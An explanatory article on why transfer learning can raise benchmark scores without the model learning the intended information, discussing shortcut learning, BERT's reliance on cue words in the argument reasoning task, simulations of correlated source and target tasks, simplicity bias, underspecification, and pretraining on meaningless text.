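# Why transfer learning can raise benchmark performance without the model learning the intended information

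## What transfer learning is meant to carry over, and what a higher score shows

In transfer learning, a machine learning developer reuses a model trained on one task, the source task, for another, the target task. Developers usually do this because they have too few labelled examples of the target task. For example, a developer with only a few hundred labelled photographs of trucks can start from a model that has learned to recognise cars from a million photographs. Wheels, windscreens and headlights look similar on both, so the reused model should need fewer truck photographs than a model trained from scratch. Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi described transfer learning for neural networks in 1976. A 1981 report on images of letters recorded both positive transfer and negative transfer, in which the earlier training makes the new task harder to learn.

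A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, and its weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a set of examples. Pretraining is the first round of training, on the source data. Developers can then train on the target data in several ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Last-layer training freezes everything except the final layer, so the truck classifier can only recombine the features that the car model already computes. Partial fine-tuning adjusts more than the final layer but not the whole network. The baseline for all of these is training from random initialisation, or "from scratch", in which the same network starts with random weights and trains on the truck photographs alone.

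Many developers now start from a foundation model, which is pretrained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many target tasks. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies of such adaptation, 473 of which contained a controlled comparison. It found no consistent ranking among freezing, partly updating and fully updating the pretrained model. The best method depended on the task, the amount of data and how the study measured success.

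### The inference and its gap

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers and a rule for scoring. The usual argument from a benchmark score to a conclusion about knowledge compares two networks that have the same architecture, train on the same target data and take the same test. One starts from pretrained weights and the other from random ones. If the pretrained network scores higher, the argument concludes that it has learned content that matters for the target task. A fair comparison supports the claim that pretraining raised the score. It cannot show that the learned content caused the increase, because pretraining changes many properties of a network at once and the score measures only their combined effect.

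Phuntsho and colleagues criticize a similar problem in medical imaging, where authors fail to distinguish whether an adapted system performs well, what the adaptation contributed, and whether the result would hold elsewhere. Only 173 of the 705 studies (24.5%) had confirmed validation on independent external data.

The intended information is what transfer is supposed to supply and what the benchmark is supposed to measure. A core feature is a property of the input that carries this information, such as the visible signs of pneumonia in the lung on a chest X-ray. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between the label and a property that does not carry the intended information. It can exist in a dataset without any model using it. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses such a correlation.

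*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One example is a pneumonia classifier that worked on scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to tell which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token that radiographers place in the picture. Because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, identifying the hospital system was enough for a reasonably good prediction.

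The ordinary test did not catch this because developers normally shuffle their data and split it at random, so the training and test items come from the same distribution. Geirhos and colleagues show the consequence with a toy problem, in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: judging by shape, counting the white pixels (moons are smaller), or going by location. People would judge by shape, but the network went by location. It scored very well on new pictures with the same layout, then fell to random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places.

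If two rules give the same answer on all but a fraction *d* of the inputs from a data source, their expected accuracies on test items from that source differ by at most *d*. For shape and location in the star-and-moon data, *d* is zero, so the two rules get the same score, and a larger test set would only measure that score more precisely. Such a test still exposes a network that has memorised its training items. But to separate a shortcut from the intended rule, an experimenter needs inputs on which the two give different answers, and someone has to decide beforehand which rule is intended.

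When several rules fit the training data, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some kinds of function rather than others. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, with every unit linked to every pixel. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, could not have used the location shortcut. Pretraining also affects which rule a network learns. It may push the network towards the core feature or the spurious one, and either can raise the score on a test set drawn in the same way as the training set.

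A higher score can therefore have explanations other than knowledge transfer. Pretrained weights may be easier to optimise from, because training proceeds quickly and steadily from them but stalls from a random start. Pretraining may have taught the model general-purpose computations, such as copying a symbol from earlier in the input, which help on almost any target task. The source and target data may share a correlated cue, so the model carries over a shortcut. The source data may have included the test items or their answers, a form of contamination that is a persistent concern with public mathematics benchmarks. The second round of training may only draw out what the model had already learned, in which case the gain isn't evidence that this round taught it anything. Several of these explanations can be true of one model, alongside real knowledge transfer.

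Geirhos and colleagues propose a rule, borrowed from animal psychology, that we should not credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains its performance. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model has the ability. Whether a shortcut does explain a given score has to be tested, and a well-documented case from language processing shows what such testing involves.

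### BERT and the argument task

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) introduced a benchmark based on warrants, the unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. Each item gives a reason, a claim and two warrants, and the task is to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The alternative, that all other search engines do redirect to Google, would support the opposite claim. Choosing between them appears to require some knowledge of search engines and monopolies, and the intended information is that knowledge applied to the argument.

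Paid online workers created the items by turning reader comments on *New York Times* debates into arguments, in eight steps. Of the 1,970 items, 1,210 were for training, 316 for development and 444 for testing. When 173 people answered ten questions each, they averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%. Guessing gives 50%, and the best neural network that Habernal and colleagues tried reached 56.0% on the test set.

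The workers wrote the alternative warrant first, then changed it as little as possible to produce the correct one. Inserting "not" is the easiest small change that reverses a sentence's meaning, which is probably how a spurious correlation got into the data.

Google pretrained BERT, a language model, on books and Wikipedia by having it fill in missing words. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned all of BERT's large version on the 1,210 training items, 20 times with different random seeds. The best run scored 77.0%, less than three points below the human average, and the median run scored 71.2%. The median is the fairer average because five of the 20 runs failed to train at all. A BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence in both directions, started with only pretrained word vectors and had a median of 55.2%. On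 the usual reading, the 16-point gap came from knowledge BERT had gained in pretraining about the world and how people argue about it.

Niven and Kao doubted this and looked for cue words. They defined a word's applicability as the number of items in which it occurs in only one of the two warrants, and its coverage as that number divided by the total number of items. Its productivity is the share of the applicable items in which the warrant containing the word is correct. With two options, a productivity above 0.5 is useful to a learner. The strongest cue was "not", with a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61 over the whole dataset.

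These figures are enough to work out what a program would score if it knew nothing except to pick the warrant with "not" in it, and guessed whenever the word did not separate the two:

accuracy = coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage) × 0.5

Over the whole dataset, the rule scores 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 57.0%. On the training items (coverage 0.66, productivity 0.65) it scores 59.9%, a clear signal that a model could learn. On the test items (coverage 0.77, productivity 0.52) it scores only 51.5%, which is about seven items out of 444 better than guessing and well within sampling error. So BERT cannot have got its score just by spotting the word "not", as is popularly claimed. If cues explain the result, BERT must have combined many of them.

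To test for that, Niven and Kao trained models on items with parts removed. When both the claim and the reason are removed, only the warrants remain, with no argument for them to support. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the wording of the warrants.

| Input given to the model | BERT Large, median | BERT Large, best | BiLSTM, median | BiLSTM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% | 55.2% | 59.2% |
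| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% | 55.0% | 60.1% |

On medians, BERT kept 17.5 of its 21.2 points above chance when it saw only the warrants and so had no argument to comprehend. Niven and Kao go a little further and conclude that spurious cues account for the entire performance. They start from BERT's best score on the warrants alone, 71.2%, add the four points that the best run gained from seeing the reason and the two it gained from seeing the claim, and arrive at 77%. This sum uses the best of many runs in every row and assumes that the two gains add up. It does not work on medians, because BERT did worse with the reason or the claim added than with the warrants alone.

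BERT led the BiLSTM by 16.0 points on full items and by 12.8 points when given only the warrants. Most of the advantage that might be credited to transferred knowledge therefore remained without the rest of the argument, which that knowledge was supposed to help BERT understand. The two networks differ in size and design as well as in pretraining, and Niven and Kao did not train a BERT from scratch, so their results don't show how much of the lead pretraining caused. But BERT, the stronger learner, did get more out of the cues. Niven and Kao found that it relied less on "not" than the simpler models did and had learned when to ignore it in favour of subtler combinations.

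### The altered test set

Niven and Kao could test this more directly because the alternative warrant supports the opposite claim. They negated the claim of every item, marked the other warrant as correct, and added these new items to the old ones. In the example, the new claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the correct warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is correct in one copy and wrong in the other, so a rule that uses only the warrants picks the same one both times and scores exactly 50%, however many cues it combines. A rule that uses the reason and the warrants also scores 50%, because the reason stays the same. To do better, a model has to relate the warrants to the claim.

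BERT, trained on the original items, scored 53.3% on the altered set in its best run and 50.5% in the median run. Niven and Kao later fixed an error in how their code set the random seeds and reran everything. The results were similar, with BERT scoring at best 77.5% on the original test and 53.9% on the altered one.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension", but BERT did score above chance on the altered test when they also included items with negated claims in the training data. They attribute this to further cues in the pairing of claims with warrants, which is plausible, since a negated claim brings cue words of its own. However, they left the demonstration to a later paper, and the figures in this one do not rule out that BERT learned something better from better data.

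The second reservation is that the altered test shows which rule the classifier used after fine-tuning on 1,210 items full of cues, but not what the pretrained weights contained beforehand. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested the weights more directly by leaving out fine-tuning. They joined the reason, one of the warrants and the claim into a single text, did the same with the other warrant, and counted a model as right if it gave the correct text the higher average probability per word. BERT Large scored 47.7% on the original items and 51.7% on the altered ones. RoBERTa-large, a similar model pretrained on far more text, scored 54.3% and 59.9%. None of the nine models they tried did worse on the altered items, as one would expect if BERT learned the cues during fine-tuning.

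Sentence probabilities are a crude measure of what a model has learned, so BERT's failure here is weak evidence that it lacks the intended information. RoBERTa scored ten points above chance on the altered set, which is weak evidence that more pretraining adds a little of that information. All of these models date from 2019 or earlier, so we can infer little from their scores about what current systems can do.

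The difficulty persists even though those models have been superseded. Altered test sets now exist for many other tasks, and work on arguments keeps finding the same pattern. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) tested four BERT-type models on 17 datasets for detecting arguments in text. All four did well on the benchmarks but struggled, to varying degrees, on datasets other than the one they had trained on. The paper attributes this to shortcut learning, but notes that the datasets also define arguments differently, and a model can hardly satisfy two conflicting definitions. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes the warrant task among 46 tasks for testing large language models and cites the original dataset as the task's source. Its overview lists the input as a claim and two warrants, and doesn't mention the reason.

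## Simulated cases: success because two tasks are correlated

Niven and Kao could search for cue words because an English sentence is easy to break into words. For most pairs of source and target tasks, nobody knows what the two have in common, so nobody can tell how much of a gain the overlap explains. A simulation avoids this problem because the experimenter sets the overlap. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, based their simulation on a story. Alice trains a network to tell cats from dogs and gives it to Bob. He freezes it, retrains only the last layer to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, and gets remarkable accuracy. Bob's skill may have contributed, but if dogs tend to appear outdoors and cats indoors, Alice unknowingly solved most of his problem when she trained the network.

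### Two features and one weighted sum

In the smallest version, each input is two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The experimenter sets the correlation between them, α, anywhere from −1 to 1. Alice's label is 1 with probability σ(*x*₁) and Bob's is 1 with probability σ(*x*₂), so each label depends on only one of the two numbers. Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

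Alice's network computes a weighted sum, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and applies the sigmoid to it. She fits the two weights to her labels, with a penalty on their squares. Bob then receives the weighted sum and can only multiply it by a number *v* that he fits to his labels.

At α = 0, Alice's weights are proportional to (1, 0), so the sum that reaches Bob is a multiple of *x*₁. Because *x*₁ is independent of *x*₂, no choice of *v* gets him above 50%. As α moves away from 0, her network puts more weight on *x*₂. The two weights are equal at α = 1 and equal but opposite at α = −1.

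This happens because of the penalty. Alice's labels depend on *x*₁ alone, so with plenty of data and no penalty the best weights would be (1, 0) at any α short of ±1. Under the penalty, two weights of 0.5 cost half as much as a single weight of 1, so some of the weight moves to *x*₂ once *x*₂ can stand in for *x*₁. The effect is easy to calculate if Alice predicts *x*₁ itself and minimises squared error plus λ times the squared weights:

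*w*₂ / *w*₁ = λα / (1 + λ − α²)

With λ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.06 at α = 0.5 and 0.31 at α = 0.9, and it reaches 1 only at α = 1. So over most of the range, Alice's network contains little of Bob's feature, and his success must come mainly from using *x*₁ as a proxy for it.

How far can that take him? Suppose the frozen network passes on only *x*₁, and simplify the labels so that Bob's is just the sign of *x*₂. His best rule is to answer with the sign of *x*₁, or with the opposite sign if α is negative. For positive α, he is wrong whenever the two signs differ. Sheppard's formula, as stated in *On the Approximability of Max-Cut on 3-Colorable Graphs* (2026), gives the probability of that as arccos(α)/π. There is a short geometric argument for it in *Optimized Covariance Design for AB Test on Social Network under Interference* (2023). Picture an arrow pointing in a random direction on a flat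 sheet. The sign of *x*₁ depends on which side of one line the arrow falls, and the sign of *x*₂ on which side of a second line. The angle between the lines is arccos(α), and the signs differ only when the arrow falls in one of the two wedges between them. Bob's accuracy is therefore

1/2 + arcsin(|α|)/π

which is 53.2% at α = 0.1, 66.7% at 0.5 and about 86% at 0.9. Nothing about *x*₂ reaches him except what *x*₁ happens to imply. The figures are higher than they would be in Mohamud and Brink's own model, where the labels are partly random and someone who knew *x*₂ exactly would still be right only about two times in three.

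If Bob uses Alice's network without any fitting, his accuracy falls below chance when the two tasks are negatively correlated. Fitting *v* corrects this, because a negative *v* reverses every answer.

Mohamud and Brink also gave Alice and Bob *k* features each, with the same correlation α between every pair of features. In this setup, weak correlations between features can make the two tasks strongly correlated. Alice's label depends on the sum of her features and Bob's on the sum of his, and for positive α the correlation between the two sums is *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α). When α is only 0.1, this is 0.53 for ten features each and 0.92 for a hundred. By the arcsine rule, Bob would score about 68% and 87%. Photographs have thousands of pixels that vary together, so two image tasks may be substantially correlated even when no single property links them strongly.

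### Two digits in one picture

For deeper networks, Mohamud and Brink joined two pictures of digits side by side. Alice's task is to name the left digit, and Bob's is to name the right one. The digits come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or SVHN, a collection of street photos of house numbers. With probability β, the right digit is the same as the left one, and otherwise it is random. β is also the correlation between Alice's answer being a given digit and Bob's answer being that same digit.

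A network that read the left half perfectly and the right half not at all would give Bob an accuracy of β + (1 − β)/10, which is 10% at β = 0, 55% at β = 0.5 and 91% at β = 0.9. At β = 0.9, he could wrongly believe that the network read right-hand digits well until he tested it on pictures made with β = 0.

Mohamud and Brink trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers and a network with six convolutional layers. When Bob retrained only the output layer, his accuracy rose steadily with β for both networks. Retraining more layers raised his accuracy further, but by less when β was high, because the later layers of Alice's network already suited his task. Mohamud and Brink suggest using this as a diagnostic. If retraining only the output layer works badly, the two tasks probably have little in common. If it works well, that would suggest a strong correlation, but it would not show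 whether Bob should want that correlation.

The result at β = 0 is surprising, because the right half doesn't help Alice there and Bob should therefore do no better than chance. The table gives results for the fully connected network.

| Left half (Alice) | Right half (Bob) | Bob, β = 0 | Alice, β = 0 | Alice, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Handwritten | about 49% | 98.13% | 99.59% |
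| Handwritten | House number | about 20% | 97.99% | 98.18% |
| House number | Handwritten | about 69% | 79.43% | 98.55% |
| House number | House number | about 19% | 79.99% | 88.03% |

Chance is 10%, so Bob does far better than guessing on handwritten digits and somewhat better on house numbers. The usual reason is that Alice's network starts with random weights on every pixel, including those on the right, and training hardly removes them. Mohamud and Brink penalized large weights, but at their settings the penalty alone would shrink a weight by less than 2% over all of Alice's training. A random mixture of pixels still differs between a 1 and an 8, and the last hidden layer gives Bob 512 values to combine.

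The random start isn't the whole explanation. For Bob's figures in the table, Alice began with all the weights from the right half at zero, as if she already knew those pixels were irrelevant. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, still moved them slightly. Each update multiplies a pixel's value by an error signal, and over a batch of 256 pictures these products do not cancel exactly. The resulting changes were enough for Bob's output layer to recover part of the right digit. Mohamud and Brink describe these results as similar to those with the ordinary random start.

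Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, also found that networks keep information they don't need for their task. They gave an untrained convolutional network images of large letters made up of small copies of another letter. A simple classifier reading the last convolutional layer could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Training the network to name one of the letters made the other harder to identify from its layers, but accuracy stayed above chance.

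So Bob's 49% and 69% are very weak evidence of what Alice's network learned. They are better treated as a baseline, and a study that compares a pretrained network only with guessing would count them as transfer. *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets* (Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues, 2021) includes a suitable control in its mathematical model, comparing frozen transferred features with both frozen random features and training from scratch. It also separately varies how similar the source and target features are and how similar the rules for turning features into labels are. For example, two tasks may use the same digits, but one sorts them into odd and even and the other into those above and below five. A network that learns to recognise digits for the first task has learned something the second task needs. This is ordinary feature reuse, whereas Bob's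 success came from luck with correlated labels.

Alice's own accuracy also rises, from 79.43% to 98.55%, as β goes from 0 to 1 when the left half is a house number and the right half a handwritten digit. The house numbers are no easier to read than before, but the network can now get the same answer from the clearer digit on the right. Mohamud and Brink checked this in the convolutional network with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to an output. At β = 0 Alice's network almost completely ignored the right half, and at β = 1 it used both. This gives Bob what he needs if his task is to read the right half, but if he wanted a network that reads house numbers, he would inherit a shortcut that relies on the handwritten digit.

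### Dogs, cats, camels and beds

The last experiment in the paper uses ordinary photographs. Alice trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 20,000 pictures of dogs and cats and reached about 94% accuracy on test pictures. Bob had four tasks. Mohamud and Brink guessed that two of them, camel against bed and cattle against bed, would correlate with Alice's task because people photograph dogs, camels and cattle mostly outdoors and cats and beds mostly indoors. They expected little correlation for the other two, coffee against coin and coffee against bread.

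Without retraining, Alice's network did very well at separating camels from beds and cattle from beds, but slightly worse than chance on the two coffee tasks. Retraining the output layer improved performance on all four tasks, with larger gains on the coffee tasks. So a network trained only on pets had learned to separate camels from beds without seeing a label for either, as expected if Bob's luck comes from the scenery.

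The same result would also be expected if camels look more like dogs than beds do. Camels and dogs have long legs and muzzles, and a network that responded to those would be reusing a core feature. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, because Mohamud and Brink guessed the correlations from common sense rather than measuring them. Pictures of camels in stables and beds on lawns would have helped to separate them. The networks are also small by current standards, and the experiments cover only images. The digit pictures are better evidence because their overlap is known exactly. Other researchers have also tracked shortcuts planted in larger networks through fine-tuning.

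### Why training prefers some cues

So far the correlation was enough to explain Bob's score. When two features both predict the label, as they do at β = 1, the network's inductive bias also matters, and an important part of that is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A single cut separates the classes if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, while four cuts are needed if the classes alternate in five bands along the line.

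When a network with one hidden layer is trained on data with one single-cut feature and one three-band feature, it provably learns to rely almost entirely on the single-cut feature, even though both features predict the label perfectly. With *d* inputs in all, the weights on the single-cut feature end up roughly √*d* times as large as those on the three-band feature, which hardly change from their starting values.

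They then joined images, much as Mohamud and Brink did later. One class had a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs among the test images did not change their predictions, while shuffling the digits ruined their accuracy. The vehicles could also be used to tell the classes apart, since one of the four networks scored 95.4% when trained on them alone.

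A network can rely on a simple cue even when more complex cues are more reliable. Shah and colleagues built data in which a threshold on one feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while several other features, each divided into seven bands, predicted it every time. Fully connected networks could learn the banded features perfectly when the simple cue was absent. Adding the simple cue lowered their score on the ordinary test to about 95%, and shuffling that cue lowered it to 50%.

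Two later papers qualify how general this is. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data, because features are hard to define in other data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the digits and vehicles again with a different measurement. It treats the top ranks of a network's weights, roughly the directions in which they act most strongly, as the network's most important features, and finds that by this measure networks generally do respond to the vehicles. This may be compatible with the finding of Shah and colleagues, who measured what changes the output, because a network can hold information in its weights that its output doesn't use. The difference matters a great deal to someone like Bob, who replaces the output layer,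 because the new layer might use that information.

The preference also changes with the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total for *N* examples has two parts:

total bits = bits to describe the rule + *N* × bits per example to correct its errors

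A simple shortcut takes few bits to describe, but each error it makes adds bits to the total. The complex rule has the lower total once the number of examples, *N*, exceeds the extra bits needed to describe it divided by the bits it saves per example. If judging by shape took 2,000 more bits to describe than judging by colour, and saved 0.1 bits per example, it would have the lower total above 20,000 examples.

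Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether the digit was above or below five. They calculated in advance the dataset sizes at which networks should switch cues, and compared these with the sizes at which trained networks did. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976, although the trained networks shifted gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch. More data did not always help. When the images also carried small watermarks that were hard to learn but highly predictive, networks relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks at larger ones.

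They also comment on pretraining, which they did not test. A pretrained network already contains some structure, so a complex rule takes fewer extra bits to describe and becomes worthwhile with less target data. This is a good argument that transfer can have real benefits, but it also applies to spurious cues. If the network has already learned a spurious cue from Alice's data, Bob's network needs almost no extra bits to use it.

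The strength of a cue matters as well as its simplicity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyzes a linear model with one core feature of strength *c* and one spurious feature of strength *s* that agrees with the label in a share *p* of cases. The spurious feature dominates when *s*(2*p* − 1) > *c*. If a hospital marking matched the diagnosis in 95% of scans, it would have to be only about 11% stronger than the signs of disease to dominate.

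Which feature a model relies on depends on the training method as well as the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to images of handwritten digits and compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features more evenly. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and gradient descent's simplicity bias favoured it. Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Some of the simplicity bias may exist before training. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a dispute over whether the bias comes from training or from the way a network's weights encode functions, since networks with random weights also show it. Hermann and Lampinen's results partly fit the second view. When two features predicted the label equally well, training favoured the one that was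 already easier to read from the untrained network.

### Equal scores from different rules

Two identical training runs often end with different shortcuts, although simplicity bias suggests they should end with the same one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on ordinary test data. These models may still behave differently on other data, and the procedure provides no basis for choosing among them.

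An underspecified problem differs from a structural failure, in which a model needs the spurious cue to get the best score on the training distribution. For example, a surgeon's ink marks around a suspicious mole may reflect information that the photograph doesn't contain, so a model that ignored them would score worse. In an underspecified problem, a model that uses the right features could score just as well as one that doesn't.

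They looked for underspecification by training the same network many times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a larger relative of Alice's network, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. When the test images were heavily pixelated, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted images.

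Pretraining did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues took one large network, already trained on about 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. The copies averaged 86.2% accuracy, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. All 30 started from the same pretrained weights, so those weights alone cannot have determined which rule each copy learned. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed only in how fine-tuning began, also varied more in performance on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test.

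D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the large version of BERT five times on the same text with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models did about equally well on the benchmark, where their scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgments. They then checked whether the models rated "a woman is walking" closer than "a man is walking" to a sentence about someone in a given profession. The correlation between this preference and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected how strongly a model relied on gender. Someone who downloads a single pretrained model and fine-tunes it once can't tell from the benchmark score where in that range their model falls.

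## Pretraining on data without the intended content

Mohamud and Brink controlled how much two tasks had in common. A more drastic experiment removes the intended information from the source data. The experimenter pretrains one network on ordinary data and a second on data that cannot contain that information, such as random strings of letters, then fine-tunes both on the same target task. A third network is trained on the target task from scratch. If the second network outperforms the third, the improvement cannot come from the missing information.

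Researchers often report the result as a share of the ordinary gain:

share kept = (score after contentless pretraining − score from scratch) / (score after ordinary pretraining − score from scratch)

Suppose a network scores 20 when trained from scratch, 50 after pretraining on data without the intended content, and 60 after ordinary pretraining. Pretraining without the content then produces 30 of the 40 points gained, or 75%. This shows that a network can get three quarters of the gain without the content, but not that the content contributed only the other quarter. The network with ordinary pretraining may still have used the content for some of those 30 points, because two networks can reach the same score in different ways. The percentage also depends on how badly the network does when trained from scratch, which varies a lot with technical choices.

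### Summaries from a model pretrained on nonsense

In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) pretrained summarization models on meaningless text. They built the text from a vocabulary of 5,000 three-letter strings, beginning with aaa, baa and caa. Each sentence had 5 to 15 of these strings, drawn independently and with equal probability, followed by a full stop. The documents had no grammar or topic, and no word made any other word more likely.

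To create tasks for these documents, Krishna and colleagues surveyed the summarisation datasets in well-cited papers from the previous ten years, chose one from each of 14 domains, and read ten examples from each. They listed 21 simple operations that the summaries seemed to require and that a program could imitate, such as copying the sentence containing a keyword, copying a quotation or finding the largest number. To make a training example, a program picked three operations, inserted meaningless keywords into a nonsense document to signal them, and wrote the resulting output. The final mixture left out five of the 21 operations, two of them because the network could not learn them.

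They pretrained T5-small, a network with about 60 million weights that turns one text into another, on 100,000 of these examples. They then fine-tuned it on four benchmarks: news articles from CNN/DailyMail and from XSum, film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and Rotowire, where the model turns basketball statistics into a match report. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same network from three other starting points: random weights, weights pretrained on the same operations applied to Wikipedia text, and the official T5 weights, which were pretrained on far more text with a different task. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a summary shares with a reference summary.

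| Starting point | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Rotten Tomatoes | Rotowire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 9.9 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| Nonsense | 35.2 | 20.4 | 15.7 | 39.1 |
| Wikipedia, same operations | 34.1 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 38.6 |
| Official T5 | 39.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 37.5 |

Pretraining on nonsense produced an average of 95% of the official T5's gain on CNN/DailyMail and Rotowire, but only 37% on XSum and Rotten Tomatoes. Comparing it with pretraining on Wikipedia is fairer, because only the text differs. The nonsense model scored slightly higher on two benchmarks and 1.9 and 3.4 points lower on the other two. Krishna and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of pretraining may come from a better starting point for optimisation, though they allow that knowledge may contribute a little.

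Their appendix suggests that real text contributes more. It reports how often a model correctly predicts the next word of the reference summary, given the words before it. They also used a second set of pretraining tasks, from earlier work, in which the network restores a shuffled or partly masked document or continues an unfinished one. With those tasks, models pretrained on Wikipedia predicted the next word more accurately than models pretrained on nonsense on all four benchmarks, including CNN/DailyMail (57.9% to 54.7%) and Rotten Tomatoes (45.3% to 28.7%). On CNN/DailyMail, however, the nonsense model had the higher ROUGE score, 35.8 to 32.0. ROUGE may understate what the real text added, because a summary made of copied sentences can share many words with the reference even if the model understands little of the article.

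Copying explains a good part of the gain from pretraining on nonsense. A network pretrained to restore shuffled sentences by writing out the whole document scored 28.6 on CNN/DailyMail. One pretrained to output only the correct order, as numbers, scored 7.2, below the score from random initialization. The pattern was the same with masked documents, where pretraining to write out the whole document led to a score of 34.5, compared with 10.2 for writing only the missing words.

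A comparison with an older design supports this. The pointer-generator is a much smaller network with a built-in mechanism for copying words from its input. It scored 29.7 on CNN/DailyMail without pretraining and 29.8 after pretraining on nonsense. T5 is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and has no such mechanism. It gained 25 points from pretraining on nonsense, but about 20 of them only brought it to the pointer-generator's score without pretraining.

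But copying can't fully explain the gains. A network that learned to copy the first sentence of a document almost perfectly scored only 9.3 on CNN/DailyMail. On Rotowire, pretraining a network to predict the second half of a nonsense document from the first half raised its score from 4.0 to 33.7. The two halves were unrelated, so there was no relationship between input and output to learn. Pretraining might still have moved the weights to a scale that makes learning easier.

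### Deleting duplicates and copying weight statistics

In *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022), Wu, Li and Liang looked for the simplest pretraining that still helps. In their Set task, the network copies a string of random symbols without the duplicates, so "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b". In the Identity task, it copies the string unchanged. They compared these tasks with the nonsense summaries of Krishna and colleagues and with LIME, an earlier set of symbol-substitution tasks modelled on deduction, induction and abduction.

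They fine-tuned T5-small on six benchmarks. In CNN/DailyMail, the model summarizes news articles. In MTOP and WebQSP, it turns a command or question into a formal query, and in SQuAD, it answers a question about a passage. In the other two, it translates Java code into C# and works out which chemicals could react to form a given product. The table gives ROUGE-1 for the summaries and the percentage of exactly correct answers for the rest.

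| Pretraining | Summaries | MTOP | WebQSP | SQuAD | Code | Chemistry | Average share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 38.6 | 28.2 | 17.2 | 57.0 | 39.2 | 0% |
| Identity | 30.2 | 68.6 | 69.8 | 26.1 | 57.8 | 40.5 | 46% |
| Nonsense summaries | 32.0 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 48.4 | 57.3 | 39.6 | 47% |
| Set | 32.8 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 40.9 | 65% |
| LIME | 33.2 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 41.1 | 67% |
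| Ordinary text | 35.8 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 77.5 | 61.6 | 43.1 | 100% |

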